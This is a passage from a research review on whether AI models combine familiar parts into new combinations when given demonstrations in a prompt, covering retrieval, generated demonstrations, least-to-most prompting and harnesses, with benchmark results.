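Every CUB item asks the same question, and the most similar photographs often show the same bird species with its name attached, so the prompt contains the answer. That explains gains of around 50 points. On OK-VQA, where the questions vary, the gains are between 1 and 3 points. On VizWiz, both Qwen models did worse with similar images than with random ones. None of these datasets holds back combinations. The CUB results show how much of the benefit of similarity can disappear when the pool doesn't contain the answer.

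### Examples that differ in one attribute

Even in bird identification, the most similar examples can lead a model to the wrong answer. For a photograph of a Magnolia Warbler, image retrieval returned mostly Myrtle Warblers, and the model answered "Myrtle Warbler". Xiong and colleagues designed CIRCLES, a method that adds examples that look like the test image but differ in an important feature.

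The model first lists the features that decide the answer, such as the bird's black head markings. For each feature, it writes a caption for the test image with only that feature changed. The program then searches for real training images that match the altered caption and come with a similar question. Half of the 32 demonstrations come from this search and half from ordinary image similarity. In the warbler example, the added photographs showed other species that lack one of the key markings, and the model answered correctly.

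This helped most where the model was weak. On CUB, it raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 65.4% with similar images to 72.0%, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B stayed at 82.2%. On OK-VQA, Gemma 3 4B gained 4.6 points, while the other three models gained less than one point or got slightly worse.

Similar questions again mattered, because an image that differs in exactly one attribute helps little if its question is about something else. Without the requirement for a similar question, accuracy on OK-VQA fell by 2 to 5 points, which put three of the four models below their scores with plain image similarity.

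The advantage of CIRCLES over image similarity also grew when close matches were scarcer. When Xiong and colleagues randomly removed up to 75% of the training examples and repeated the CUB test, the relative advantage rose from 10% to 16% for Gemma 3 4B, and from about 1% to 4% for Gemma 3 12B. The method might therefore help with new combinations, which also lack close matches in the pool. But random removal leaves fewer examples of every species, while a compositional split removes particular combinations completely, and nobody seems to have tried CIRCLES on such a split.

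### Splitting the question

Some questions combine several steps, and a demonstration may match only one of them. Dang and colleagues split such questions into simpler ones. For "Are there men to the left of the person holding the umbrella?", a language model writes five questions, starting with whether there is an umbrella in the image and ending with the original question. The vision-language model, OpenFlamingo, answers them in order, with its earlier answers in the prompt.

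Their method, SADL, splits the demonstrations in the same way. The training data has answers only to the full questions, so OpenFlamingo has to answer the smaller questions itself. If its last answer differs from the known answer, it gets the correct answer and starts again. Some of its earlier answers may still be wrong, since only the last one can be checked.

The benefit came from using similar demonstrations and split questions together. These are the scores on CRIC, a dataset of questions that combine a photograph with everyday knowledge:

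| Question | Generic or random demonstrations | Similar demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whole | 24.6% | 26.5% |
| Split into steps | 27.8% | 39.5% |

Using similar examples raised OpenFlamingo's score by 2 points when it answered the whole question at once and by nearly 12 when it worked in steps. Perhaps similar examples help more when it is clear which part of the example matches which part of the problem. Shuffling the intermediate answers among the smaller questions lowered the score to 30.5%, which fits that explanation. However, the four scores behind these two gains come from slightly different set-ups, and Dang and colleagues tested only one vision-language model.

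On GQA itself, SADL raised accuracy from 30.4% to 40.7%. Much of this gain may come from giving the right kind of answer, such as naming a colour when the question asks for one. The share of these valid answers rose from 67.6% to 92.5%. Consistency, which measures whether a model's answers to related questions agree, fell slightly, from 9.6% to 9.0%. It should have risen if the model had become much better at combining the parts of a scene.

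Dang and colleagues also used GQA-OOD, which separates questions with common answers from questions whose answers are rare. This is the only result for SADL that resembles a gap:

| Method | Common answers | Rare answers | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 27.5% | 21.2% | 6.4 points | 23% |
| SADL | 39.3% | 27.8% | 11.5 points | 29% |

Accuracy rose on both usual and unusual items, but the gap between them grew on both measures. A rare answer is not the same as a new combination. SADL also changes the questions as well as the demonstrations, so the result can't be attributed to similarity alone. The result does show that a method with similar demonstrations can improve performance on unusual items and still do better on usual ones.

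### Newer models gain less

Dogan and colleagues built FewMMBench, a test set with tasks ranging from counting objects to putting events in order. They gave 26 open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, either random examples or ones with similar images and text. When given four examples, 11 models did better with similar ones and 15 with random ones. Compared with random examples, similar ones raised a model's score by at most 1.4 points and lowered it by at most 3.5, with an average loss of about 0.6.

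Demonstrations of any kind make little difference to many of these models. InternVL3 8B, for example, scored 82.6% with no demonstrations, 82.5% with four random ones and 82.4% with four similar ones. But the base version of Qwen2-VL 7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, rose from 36.2% to 79.1% with random demonstrations and to 77.9% with similar ones. It probably improved by learning how to answer a multiple-choice question, which any example can show.

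The effect of similar demonstrations varied by task. They gave clear gains in telling singular from plural and modest ones in judging spatial relations. The effect on recognising attributes, which includes choosing between captions that assign attributes differently, was small and varied by model. This resembles what Guo and Wray found with swapped captions for kitchen videos. FewMMBench doesn't keep test combinations out of its pool, so its results measure accuracy in general, not specifically on new combinations.

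Models that reason in writing may do worse with similar examples than with random ones. Huang and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 11B with LLaVA-CoT, a version of it trained to explain its reasoning before answering. Llama did better with similar examples than with random ones on three datasets. LLaVA-CoT consistently did worse with similar examples, especially on questions that needed more reasoning.

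Huang and colleagues suggest that similar questions often have similar answers, which a model can copy, but may need quite different reasoning. They suggest that random examples would at least show a variety of approaches. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the comparison involves only one pair of models. Examples also did little for LLaVA-CoT in general. On M³CoT, a set of multi-step questions, it scored 56.3% with no examples and 54.6% with the number of examples that worked best.

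Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of new combinations. With older models, they took questions from OK-VQA and drew demonstrations from either the same dataset or TextVQA, which is about reading text in images. Retrieval beat random selection when the demonstrations came from OK-VQA but did worse when they came from TextVQA. Similarity may therefore stop helping when the pool has nothing close enough to the test item. But the two datasets also differ in the form of their answers, and Huang and colleagues found that this alone can cause errors. For instance, OpenFlamingo lost credit for a correct answer because it used two words instead of one.

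### Demonstrations that draw attention to the image

Wang and colleagues got much larger gains without choosing demonstrations by similarity. They asked models about images of familiar things with an unexpected property, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. Models often give the usual answer, two legs or an octagon.

For each of five tasks, Wang and colleagues drew ten fixed sets of demonstrations and used them for every test question. Each set had a balance of the possible answers, and of ordinary and altered images, wherever possible. A model might see a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot before the question about the peacock. These are the changes in accuracy between no demonstrations and 16:

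| Model | Ordinary images | Altered images | Change in absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | −1.6 points | +15.1 points | −16.7 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +2.9 points | +27.2 points | −24.3 points |

Nearly all of the gain was on the altered images. If the demonstrations had only taught the models how to phrase an answer, accuracy should have risen about equally on both kinds of image. Models of around 30 billion parameters from four other families also improved overall, by 11.5 to 30.3 points.

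"Three-legged" and "peacock" are familiar parts in a combination that is rare in the models' training data, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to a compositional gap. It differs from a compositional split because the demonstrations include altered images with correct answers, which show the model that the usual answer can be wrong. Wang and colleagues also didn't test similar demonstrations for comparison. Given how image similarity works, retrieval for the three-legged peacock seems likely to return ordinary peacocks with the answer "two", which would reinforce the mistake.

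They did find evidence that the familiar object makes the model more likely to give the usual answer. They identified the parts of the model's internal representation of the image that corresponded to the object, such as "peacock", and blocked them while the model answered. With no demonstrations, this raised Gemma 4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of other parts, chosen at random, helped less. So the object is likely to dominate image similarity, but it can also be what the model needs to ignore.

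With demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B improved by 29.4 points at counting in altered images but got 6.3 points worse on ordinary ones, so the gap narrowed partly because the model did worse on familiar cases. Qwen3-VL 8B got 11.5 points worse at judging the direction of objects in unusual positions. Demonstrations also didn't reliably help models count 8 to 16 simple shapes, where no familiar object could mislead them. For some numbers, including 10 and 15, accuracy was lower than without demonstrations. Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can bring out an ability the model already has but rarely make a weak one reliable.

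## What can be done when no similar example exists?

If the demonstration pool has nothing close to a new combination, reranking its examples won't help. Researchers have instead tried generating demonstrations for the item at hand or breaking the item into pieces that the model can already handle. Both approaches have greatly raised accuracy on new combinations, and accuracy on a few benchmarks is now nearly perfect. But in all of these methods, the structure of the task comes from a generator trained on very similar tasks, from people who know the grammar, or from practice on tasks that divide in the same way.

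### Demonstrations made to order

*Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning* (Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin, 2023) studies a case where retrieval is harder because the right answer depends on a scene as well as on words. It uses gSCAN, a simulated world in which an agent on a grid of 36 cells follows instructions such as "push a small red circle while spinning". The model has to produce exactly the right sequence of actions (turn left, walk, push and so on). gSCAN has about 368,000 training examples, one test set of familiar instructions and seven test sets of new ones.

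Four of the seven are new only in their input. In one, the target is a red square, which appears in the training grids but never as the target. A Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, already scores 96% to 100% on these four without any demonstrations. The other three require new sequences of actions:

- In Split D, the target is southwest of the agent, and no training example takes that route.
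- In Split G, the instruction includes "cautiously", which occurs once in the training data.
- In Split H, the agent has to pull an object "while spinning". The training data has pushing while spinning and other kinds of pulling, but not this pair.

Split H is the closest to the other compositional splits. The same Transformer got 22% of it right.

Training examples usually come from a different grid than the test example. In one grid, "push a red circle" could mean turning left, walking two cells and pushing, while in another the agent might have to walk five cells and then turn right. Even the closest training grid differs from the test grid in about 10 of its 36 cells on average, so a retrieved example can match the instruction but show an irrelevant route.

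To test how much the grid matters, Spilsbury and colleagues wrote rules that pick ideal demonstrations, which show the target object and include the right verb with other adverbs and the right adverb with other verbs. Accuracy on Split H was 86% when the demonstrations took place in the test grid and 0% when the same instructions came with other grids. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the grid, because some of the ideal instructions had no training example and were left out of the prompts with other grids. Only 19% of those prompts showed both the right verb and the right adverb with the target object.

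Their method, DemoGen, generates demonstrations for the test grid itself. For "pull a red circle while spinning", it would work like this:

1. A small language model hides about 20% of the instruction and fills the gaps, 2,048 times. This could produce "push a red circle while spinning" and "pull a red circle hesitantly".
2. The program removes duplicates and the original instruction, then keeps the 16 that a scoring model rates as most likely.
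3. A second network, trained on the ordinary training set, works out the actions for each of the 16 in the test grid.
4. A third network receives these demonstrations with the original instruction and writes the answer.

Spilsbury and colleagues trained the third network from scratch to use demonstrations, partly to rule out earlier exposure to the test. At every training step, they shuffled the symbols for the actions, so that "walk" might become "turn right" and "turn right" might become "turn left". The network then couldn't memorise which symbol goes with which word and had to infer it from the demonstrations. Without the shuffling, DemoGen's accuracy on Split H fell from 80% to 18%.

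These are the results, with the gaps calculated from them:

| Demonstrations | Familiar instructions | Split H | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22% | 78 points |
| Random instructions, test grid | 77% | 15% | 62 points |
| Ideal instructions, other grids | 99% | 0% | 99 points |
| Retrieved, similar actions | 99% | 17% | 82 points |
| Retrieved, coverage | 99% | 56% | 43 points |
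| Generated by DemoGen | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| Ideal instructions, test grid | 100% | 86% | 14 points |

DemoGen narrowed the gap by raising accuracy on the new combination, with no loss on familiar instructions. Coverage selection also did much better than giving the model no demonstrations. It first found the 128 training examples with the most similar instructions and grids, then chose from these a set that covered the words and word pairs in the instruction.

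The other retrieval method guessed the correct actions and fetched examples with similar actions. It never found a set that showed both the right verb and the right adverb with the target object. Levy and colleagues had the same trouble when T5's wrong guesses led their coverage selection to pick poor examples.

On Split H, only 56% of DemoGen's demonstrations had an instruction that made sense in the grid and the right actions for it. The third network could apparently ignore the bad ones as long as the useful ones were there. Removing every demonstration with the right verb cut accuracy to 21%, and removing those with the right adverb cut it to 30%.

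### Where generated demonstrations fail

DemoGen scored 3% on Split D and 0% on Split G. It failed on Split D partly because the second network had never learned to reach a target in the southwest. Only 24% of that network's demonstrations were correct. Ideal demonstrations raised accuracy to 50% on Split D but left it at 0% on Split G.

Spilsbury and colleagues trace the difference to the pattern of actions in the answers. To pull while spinning, the agent repeats four left turns and a pull. Pushing while spinning follows the same pattern with a push in place of the pull, so the pattern was common in the training data. Ignoring which symbols fill the pattern, about 6% of the training data matches the one Split D needs, and 0.0001% matches the one Split G needs. DemoGen can therefore put a familiar action into a familiar pattern, but these results don't show that it can build a new pattern.

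Generation's advantage over retrieval was also mostly limited to Split H. On two related datasets, ReaSCAN and GSRR, the best retrieval method did about as well as generation. The researchers suggest that retrieval found closer matches in these datasets. That explanation fits ReaSCAN, where the nearest training grid is almost identical to the test grid, but not GSRR, where the nearest grids are less similar than those in gSCAN. On a ReaSCAN test with longer descriptions of the target, a network without demonstrations scored 67% and DemoGen only 28%.

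More natural wording made the task harder. After GPT-3.5 paraphrased the instructions, DemoGen scored 59% on Split H and coverage selection scored 44%, though the coverage selection score varied widely between training runs.

The method also did not work when ChatGPT was prompted without fine-tuning. Spilsbury and colleagues called its results with generated or retrieved demonstrations "very poor" and reported that it often invented actions. After they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 on prompts with demonstrations, it scored 60% on Split H with DemoGen, against 15% and 6% with the two retrieval methods. This is some evidence that generated demonstrations can help a pretrained model, but only after training on the task.

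### Solving a command piece by piece

In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) kept the demonstrations fixed and divided the question instead. The model first lists easier problems that lead up to the full one. It then solves them in order, and a program adds each answer to the prompt for the next.

The SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes five steps:

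| Command | Translation |
|---|---|
| look right | `"TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK"` |
| look around right | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4` |
| look around right thrice | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3` |
| walk twice | `"WALK" * 2` |
| the full command | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3 + "WALK" * 2` |

A script then expands the last line into 26 actions. At each step, the model only has to make one small change to an answer already in the prompt, or join two answers.

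Zhou and colleagues wrote eight demonstrations of how to split a command and 14 of how to translate one. They compared the method with plain demonstrations and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the demonstrations include reasoning steps. These are the scores on the SCAN split whose test commands need longer outputs than any in training:

| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 (Codex) |
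|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4% | 6.0% | 16.7% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Least-to-most | 60.7% | 76.0% | 99.7% |

The chain-of-thought prompt had the same 14 translations with the same explanations, so the gain came from splitting the command. *From Frege to chatGPT*, a 2024 review of research on compositionality, credits both chain-of-thought prompting and splitting the command with the rise to 99.7%, although chain-of-thought prompting did slightly worse than plain demonstrations.

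Codex made 13 errors in the whole test set, all when combining pieces. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice", for example by turning four repetitions done three times into nine instead of 12. In the other seven, it treated "after" as "and", which put the two halves in the wrong order.

Accuracy was the same on SCAN's other splits and on the full dataset. However, the splits are less informative here than in the retrieval experiments, because the 14 translations are the same for every command and Zhou and colleagues wrote them to cover the meaning of the whole language. The experiment therefore tests whether the model can apply rules it has already seen to longer commands, not whether it can cope when the pool leaves something out.

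### Sentences that are harder to split

SCAN has about 20 words and 20 grammar rules, which makes it unusually easy to divide into pieces. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, found three obstacles to using the same method on CFQ and COGS. The sentences have more complicated grammar. One prompt can't hold all the vocabulary, since CFQ has more than 50 types and relations and COGS has hundreds of verbs. A piece's meaning can also depend on its context. In one CFQ question, "art director" refers to the person who art-directed a particular film, and in another it is a profession, so the two uses have different translations.

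Dynamic least-to-most prompting also has Codex split each sentence, but chooses new demonstrations for each one. For CFQ, Codex parses the question in five stages. It marks the noun phrases, then the clauses inside the sentence, then the verb phrases. It then labels the parts of speech and reduces verbs to their basic forms, so that "wrote" becomes "write". Each stage has its own prompt with worked examples, and a few lines of Python assemble the results into a tree.

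The program then looks for demonstrations that together cover the tree. It starts from the top by matching sentence patterns without the specific words. "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed" (the dataset's own grammar) becomes "What V N that M and M V", where V is a verb, N a noun and M a named person or film. It also works from the bottom, making sure that each phrase is covered by at least one demonstration, preferably in a similar position. For "M1 and M2 employed", it would choose an example with "M1 and M2 produced" over one with "art director employed". This is a form of coverage selection, but it uses a parse of the question and doesn't require a guess at the answer.

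Finally, Codex answers a series of increasingly complex questions, ending with the original. Each question is a complete sentence, such as "What was produced by an art director", so that it keeps enough context to have a definite meaning.

Drozdov and colleagues' method averaged 95.0% accuracy over CFQ's three maximum compound divergence splits and scored 99.2% on the new combinations in COGS. They don't report accuracy on familiar combinations separately, but it could be at most five points higher on CFQ and one point higher on COGS. The COGS result is a large improvement on plain prompting. In An and colleagues' experiments, Codex got only 26% of the most deeply nested sentences right, even with demonstrations of similar structure. Drozdov and colleagues use a program that applies the same prompt repeatedly, removing one layer of nesting each time, so Codex never has to handle 12 layers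 at once.

Splitting the question only partly explains the high score on CFQ. In a sample of 500 test questions from one split, the score was 80.8% with plain demonstrations, 87.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 94.4% with the dynamic method. In the same year, PaLM had averaged 8.4% over the three splits with similar demonstrations.

The models and splits differ, and a vote over 16 outputs helped the plain method. But Drozdov and colleagues also replaced Freebase's long identifiers with readable names such as `art_directed`, deleted redundant clauses and ignored the order of clauses in scoring. The same changes shifted a fine-tuned T5's score by only one or two points. A prompted model can't learn the identifiers from 96,000 examples, so readable names probably help it more, which would fit what Bogin and colleagues found with Python.

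The method needs much less data than fine-tuning but a lot of manual design work. For CFQ, the pool was a random 1% of the training set, or 1,000 examples. The researchers still had to design the parsing stages, write the prompts, add a fixed list of basic demonstrations and rename 52 properties by hand, which took about an hour. For COGS, they picked 89 examples so that the pool included every verb of certain types and every kind of verb phrase, and put another 28 in every prompt. They used their knowledge of what the sentences in each dataset could look like to write the prompts.

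### A model that learns to divide the task

The program that runs these prompts is a simple harness, the software around a model that controls what goes into each prompt and what happens to each output. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) investigated whether a model could learn to do the dividing itself.

Many harnesses add every step to a single growing prompt. On a long task, that prompt may become unlike anything in the model's training data, even if each step is easy. In the Recursive Language Model, the harness that did best in testing, the long text stays outside the prompt as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives the question and whatever its code prints, up to 20,000 characters at a time. Its code can also send pieces of the text to fresh copies of the model and collect their answers.

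Zhang and colleagues call a task "locally in-distribution" if each call gets a familiar input that the model can handle, even when the task as a whole is new. In one of their examples, from a test of counting and comparing called OOLONG, the model has to decide whether more of the questions in a list have a place or a person as the answer. The list had 787 questions in a training task and 6,374 in a similar test task. In both cases, the main model wrote a program that sent out the questions in batches of 20, counted the labels that came back and compared the totals. The longer list took 321 calls instead of 41, but the batches looked much the same in both tasks.

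An input counts as familiar if the model can respond to it reasonably, whether or not it resembles the training data. This loose definition makes it hard to separate the claim that the pieces were familiar from the claim that the method worked. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked, independently of the final score, whether the main model reused procedures that had succeeded in training and whether the separate calls gave correct answers.

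They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers on short tasks. One copy learned inside the harness and another without it. These are the scores out of 100 on the long versions, before and after training on the short versions of all six tasks together:

| Task | Length compared with training | Bare model | Model in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
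| MRCRv2 (find hidden passages) | 64 times | 0 → 1 | 2 → 88 |
| GraphWalks (follow links in a network) | 2–8 times | 8 → 8 | 30 → 98 |
| LongBench Pro (mixed questions) | 8 times | 30 → 37 | 26 → 40 |
| OOLONG (count and compare) | 8 times | 32 → 32 | 32 → 60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (find matching pairs of users) | 4 times | 24 → 28 | 18 → 75 |
| Ada-LEval (pick the best answer) | 16 times | 28 → 36 | 24 → 46 |

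The harness made little difference before training, when the model averaged 22 with it and 20 without it. After training, the averages were 68 and 24. The bare model learned the short tasks easily and often scored higher on them than the model in the harness, but little of this learning transferred to the long tasks. Each test had 20 to 115 items, so the small leads on LongBench Pro and Ada-LEval could be due to chance.

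Some of the gain has little to do with composing the model's abilities. The texts in MRCRv2 run from 2 to 4 million tokens, while the bare model normally handles roughly 262,000. On GraphWalks, ordinary code can solve nearly all of the task. A trained version that could run Python but not call other copies of the model scored 84 on GraphWalks but 0 on OOLONG, which requires reading and labeling each question.

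OOLONG is better evidence. In its separate calls, the model labelled 86% of questions correctly in the short tasks and 84% in the long ones, about the same as before training, so it had mainly learned how to divide the work. The pieces did get harder in Ada-LEval, where accuracy on the separate calls fell from 93% in the short tasks to 83% in the long ones.

Some of what the model learned also carried over to other subjects. On a version of OOLONG about spam, the trained harness scored 56 and the trained bare model 36. On two document-ranking tasks that were not in the training mix, the harness led 30 to 23 and 19 to 8. In a separate run, the model trained on ranking tweets reused almost the same program to rank chatbot conversations, giving each item a score from 1 to 10 and then sorting.

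These experiments test transfer to longer tasks and new subjects. They don't use a compositional split, so they don't measure a compositional gap. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's weights, so this is a different remedy from putting better examples in a prompt.

### When the task divides differently

Reusing a procedure helps only if it suits the new task. In one case, a model in Pi, a more conventional harness, asked a helper to count two OOLONG labels with a text search, although the file doesn't contain the labels. The model got counts of 12 and 1, and its answer happened to be right. On a file eight times longer, it repeated this procedure, got the same counts and gave the same answer, which was now wrong.

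Zhang and colleagues also tried the trained models on eight harder benchmarks that don't directly share a structure with the training tasks. These are the average scores:

| Model | Bare | Harness, untrained | Trained on short tasks | Trained on purpose-built tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.5 | 46.1 | 48.5 | 52.9 |

For the weaker model, training on the short tasks only made up for the performance it had lost in the harness. The stronger model did much better in the harness even before training, but gained just 2.4 points from the same training.

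The purpose-built tasks helped more because their designer, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had seen separate examples from each benchmark. It worked out a program that could solve them and created artificial tasks with the same kind of solution. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on transcripts of successful attempts at these tasks instead of using reinforcement learning, its average rose to 58.5. The method still needed knowledge of how to divide the task, which this time came from another AI model.

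Their last experiment comes closest to testing composition. They took 87 tasks that the fine-tuned model solved 97.5% of the time and strung them together in random groups of four, where each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks didn't affect one another, the model should have finished about 90% of the groups (0.975⁴), but it finished 55.2%. The 97.5% probably overstates the model's success rate a little, because the researchers picked tasks that it was good at, but a 35-point shortfall is still a clear failure to combine familiar parts.

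Training the model to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of the harness raised the figure to 77.5%, but suggesting this in the prompt without the training lowered it to 47.2%.

### What each method takes for granted

Least-to-most prompting depends on someone knowing how to split the problem into steps. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 62.4%, compared with 60.9% for chain-of-thought prompting, a much smaller gain than on SCAN. Zhou and colleagues found that Codex often couldn't find the right steps itself, but when a person supplied them, it could solve almost every problem it had previously failed. They also found that a prompt for splitting mathematics problems did not work for common-sense questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The method is therefore most useful where the grammar is known and fixed, as in a query language or a set of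 device commands.

DemoGen doesn't need a written grammar, but it needs a large training set and a network that can already solve slightly altered versions of the test item. It also assumes that changing a few words produces a useful neighbour. That assumption is reasonable in gSCAN, where every instruction follows the same short template, but less so for free-form requests.

The Recursive Language Model can learn through practice how to divide the work, so its designer has less to do when short versions of the task are available. But each piece must make sense on its own. This is true of OOLONG, where each question can be labelled without the others, but in CFQ, translating "art director" requires the rest of the sentence.

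None of the three approaches looks easy to apply to the kitchen videos. A program could invent a scene that ends in "cut celery" as a demonstration, but that requires working out what a cook would plausibly do just before cutting celery, which is close to the original problem. There is also no obvious way to split the prediction of a single next action into parts, because the verb and the noun both depend on the whole scene.

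## If the prompt shows every needed part, does the model combine them?

Models often don't, at least those released up to late 2025. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on grid puzzles. The model solved 39 of 50 when the prompt demonstrated the same combination of moves, but only 14 of 50 when the combination was new. Four other studies found that models struggled to combine parts that were all in the prompt. Some of these failures probably had other causes, such as contradictory demonstrations or a ban on writing out reasoning. Prompts that labelled the steps prevented many of the errors.

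### Finding the parts and combining them

A model can get a new combination wrong because the prompt lacks one of the parts, or because it has all the parts and fails to put them together. The retrieval experiments rarely separate these two failures. For instance, the similar demonstrations that Levy and colleagues chose left out some of the structures in the answer, so Codex may have lacked parts it needed. A prompt that contains every part rules out the first failure. But the model could still misread a part, so a good test also checks whether it can handle each part alone.

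McPheat, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *DecompSR*, made this check with short stories about where objects are. Each sentence places one object relative to another, such as "XAV is positioned right to XH". The model then has to give the direction of one object from another. A program builds each story from a walk across a grid that never returns to the same point, so the answer depends on every sentence. These are the scores with five demonstrations for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, which reasons before it answers:

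| Sentences to combine | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 60% | 83% |
| 5 | 29% | 65% |
| 10 | 21% | 52% |

Random guessing among the eight possible directions would be right 12.5% of the time. Both models almost always answered correctly when given one sentence, but GPT-4o got 40% of the questions wrong when given two.

GPT-4o did far better when it didn't have to combine anything. McPheat and colleagues had it translate each sentence into a logical fact, and a program called clingo worked out the answer from the facts. With ten sentences, this scored about 90%, compared with 21% for GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o could evidently read the sentences, so most of its errors must have come from combining them. (With 100 sentences, the score fell to about 20%, since a single bad translation can spoil the answer.)

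Stronger models could handle longer stories, but the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped significantly at 50 sentences and was close to chance at 100. These stories mostly test productivity, because a longer story requires the model to repeat the same kind of step more times.

Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, show how much it helps to have the parts in the prompt. They asked models to translate questions into SPARQL, a query language, for DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. One question asks who is both the spouse of Marian Shields Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama. The correct query has three conditions, with X and Y standing for unknown people, and returns Y:

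- Marian Shields Robinson has a child, X.
- X has a spouse, Y.
- Y is a parent of Malia Obama.

The query for "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?" contains the first two conditions. The query for "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?" contains the last one. A model with both queries in its prompt only has to merge them.

Schmidt and colleagues compared ordinary demonstrations with sets that covered every condition in the answer. They scored each query by F1, which is 1 if it returns exactly the right results and 0 if it returns none of them. In the harder versions of the test, the demonstrations contained smaller pieces of the answer. These are the average scores for the best prompted model, which was Llama 3.3 70B in every case but one:

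| Version | Ordinary demonstrations | Demonstrations covering every part |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Medium | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Hard | 0.08 | 0.51 |

Much of the original failure therefore came from difficulty finding the parts. With ordinary demonstrations, the models scored only 0.51 on the hard version even on questions with a single condition, probably because they didn't know DBpedia's names for things. Supplying the parts raised scores by between 0.39 and 0.48, but the results were still far from perfect.

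Llama could combine a few parts quite well. On the hard version, it scored 0.89 on smaller questions and 0.51 on the larger test questions, though the researchers had tuned its prompt on the smaller ones. They also calculated a score that counts a wrong answer as a failure to combine parts only if the model had correctly answered simpler questions that together covered all the parts. Llama scored between 0.33 and 0.52 on this measure. A right answer also lowers the score if the model got one of the simpler questions wrong, so these scores don't isolate failures to combine.

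### How demonstrating a part can hurt

Extra demonstrations of the parts can even lower accuracy. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tested this with nine tasks that each combine two simple skills. In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words". The prompt doesn't explain the symbols, so the model has to learn them from demonstrations like these:

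| Input | Answer | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand | Opposites |
| `Sad Less #` | Less Sad | Swap |
| `* Eager Proud #` | Humble Listless | Both |

The test item is `* Rich Humble #`. Replacing each word with its opposite gives "Poor Proud", and then swapping the words gives the correct answer, "Proud Poor". Models often applied only one of these skills, which here would produce "Poor Proud" or "Humble Rich".

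Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models, mostly from Meta and Mistral, with varying numbers of demonstrations. Adding demonstrations of the combined task raised accuracy, but accuracy usually fell when they increased the demonstrations of each single skill from two to 30. Llama 13B's accuracy fell by an average of 7.5%.

The models seemed to fail because they treated the test item as another example of whichever task was common in the prompt. When the prompt had more demonstrations of opposites, they more often gave the opposites without swapping them. The symbols largely caused this. When the researchers used a different symbol for the combined task, adding demonstrations of the single skills had little effect.

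This test is easier than a compositional split in one respect. Most of the prompts included the same pair of skills applied to other words, so the model didn't have to work out that the skills could be combined.

### Labelling the steps

Showing the intermediate step in the combined demonstrations did not reliably fix the problem. In this format, a demonstration of the test item above would show `* Rich Humble #`, then `Poor Proud #`, then `Proud Poor`. Given `* Grow Respect #`, one model correctly wrote `Shrink Disrespect #` but then answered "Respect Grow" instead of "Disrespect Shrink". In the second step, it swapped the words but also replaced each with its opposite, which restored the original words.

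Liu and colleagues then put all the demonstrations into one format, with question marks for the missing steps. They call this expanded chain-of-thought:

| Skill | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | `* Rich Humble #` | `Poor Proud #` | `Proud Poor` |
| Opposites | `* Dry Lie` | `Wet Stand` | `???` |
| Swap | `???` | `Sad Less #` | `Less Sad` |

The format makes it clear that finding opposites is the first operation and swapping is the second. With 30 demonstrations of each skill and two of the combination, accuracy over the nine tasks was:

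| Model | Plain | Intermediate steps | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 70B | 71.3% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| Average of all 12 models | 63.6% | 66.7% | 73.4% |

Labelled steps gave the best result for 10 of the 12 models. Llama 3.3 did as well with ordinary intermediate steps, so stronger models may not need the labels. The labels require someone to know the order of the steps in advance, as least-to-most prompting does.

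A theoretical result in the same paper suggests why the labels help. Suppose a task has T steps, and each step uses one of H possible skills. A learner that treats the whole task as a single unit can get its error below ε, with probability 1 − δ, if it has this many examples of the combined task:

(T × ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A learner that sees the intermediate results and knows which step each example belongs to can identify every skill with this many examples of each step:

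(ln H + ln(T/δ)) / ε₀

Here, ε₀ is a lower limit on how often any two skills give different answers. With 100 possible skills, δ = 0.05 and both error terms set to 0.1, going from two steps to five raises the first number from about 122 to 260, but the second only from about 83 to 92. The theorem shows that a suitable learning procedure exists, but not that language models use one.

### Demonstrated and new combinations

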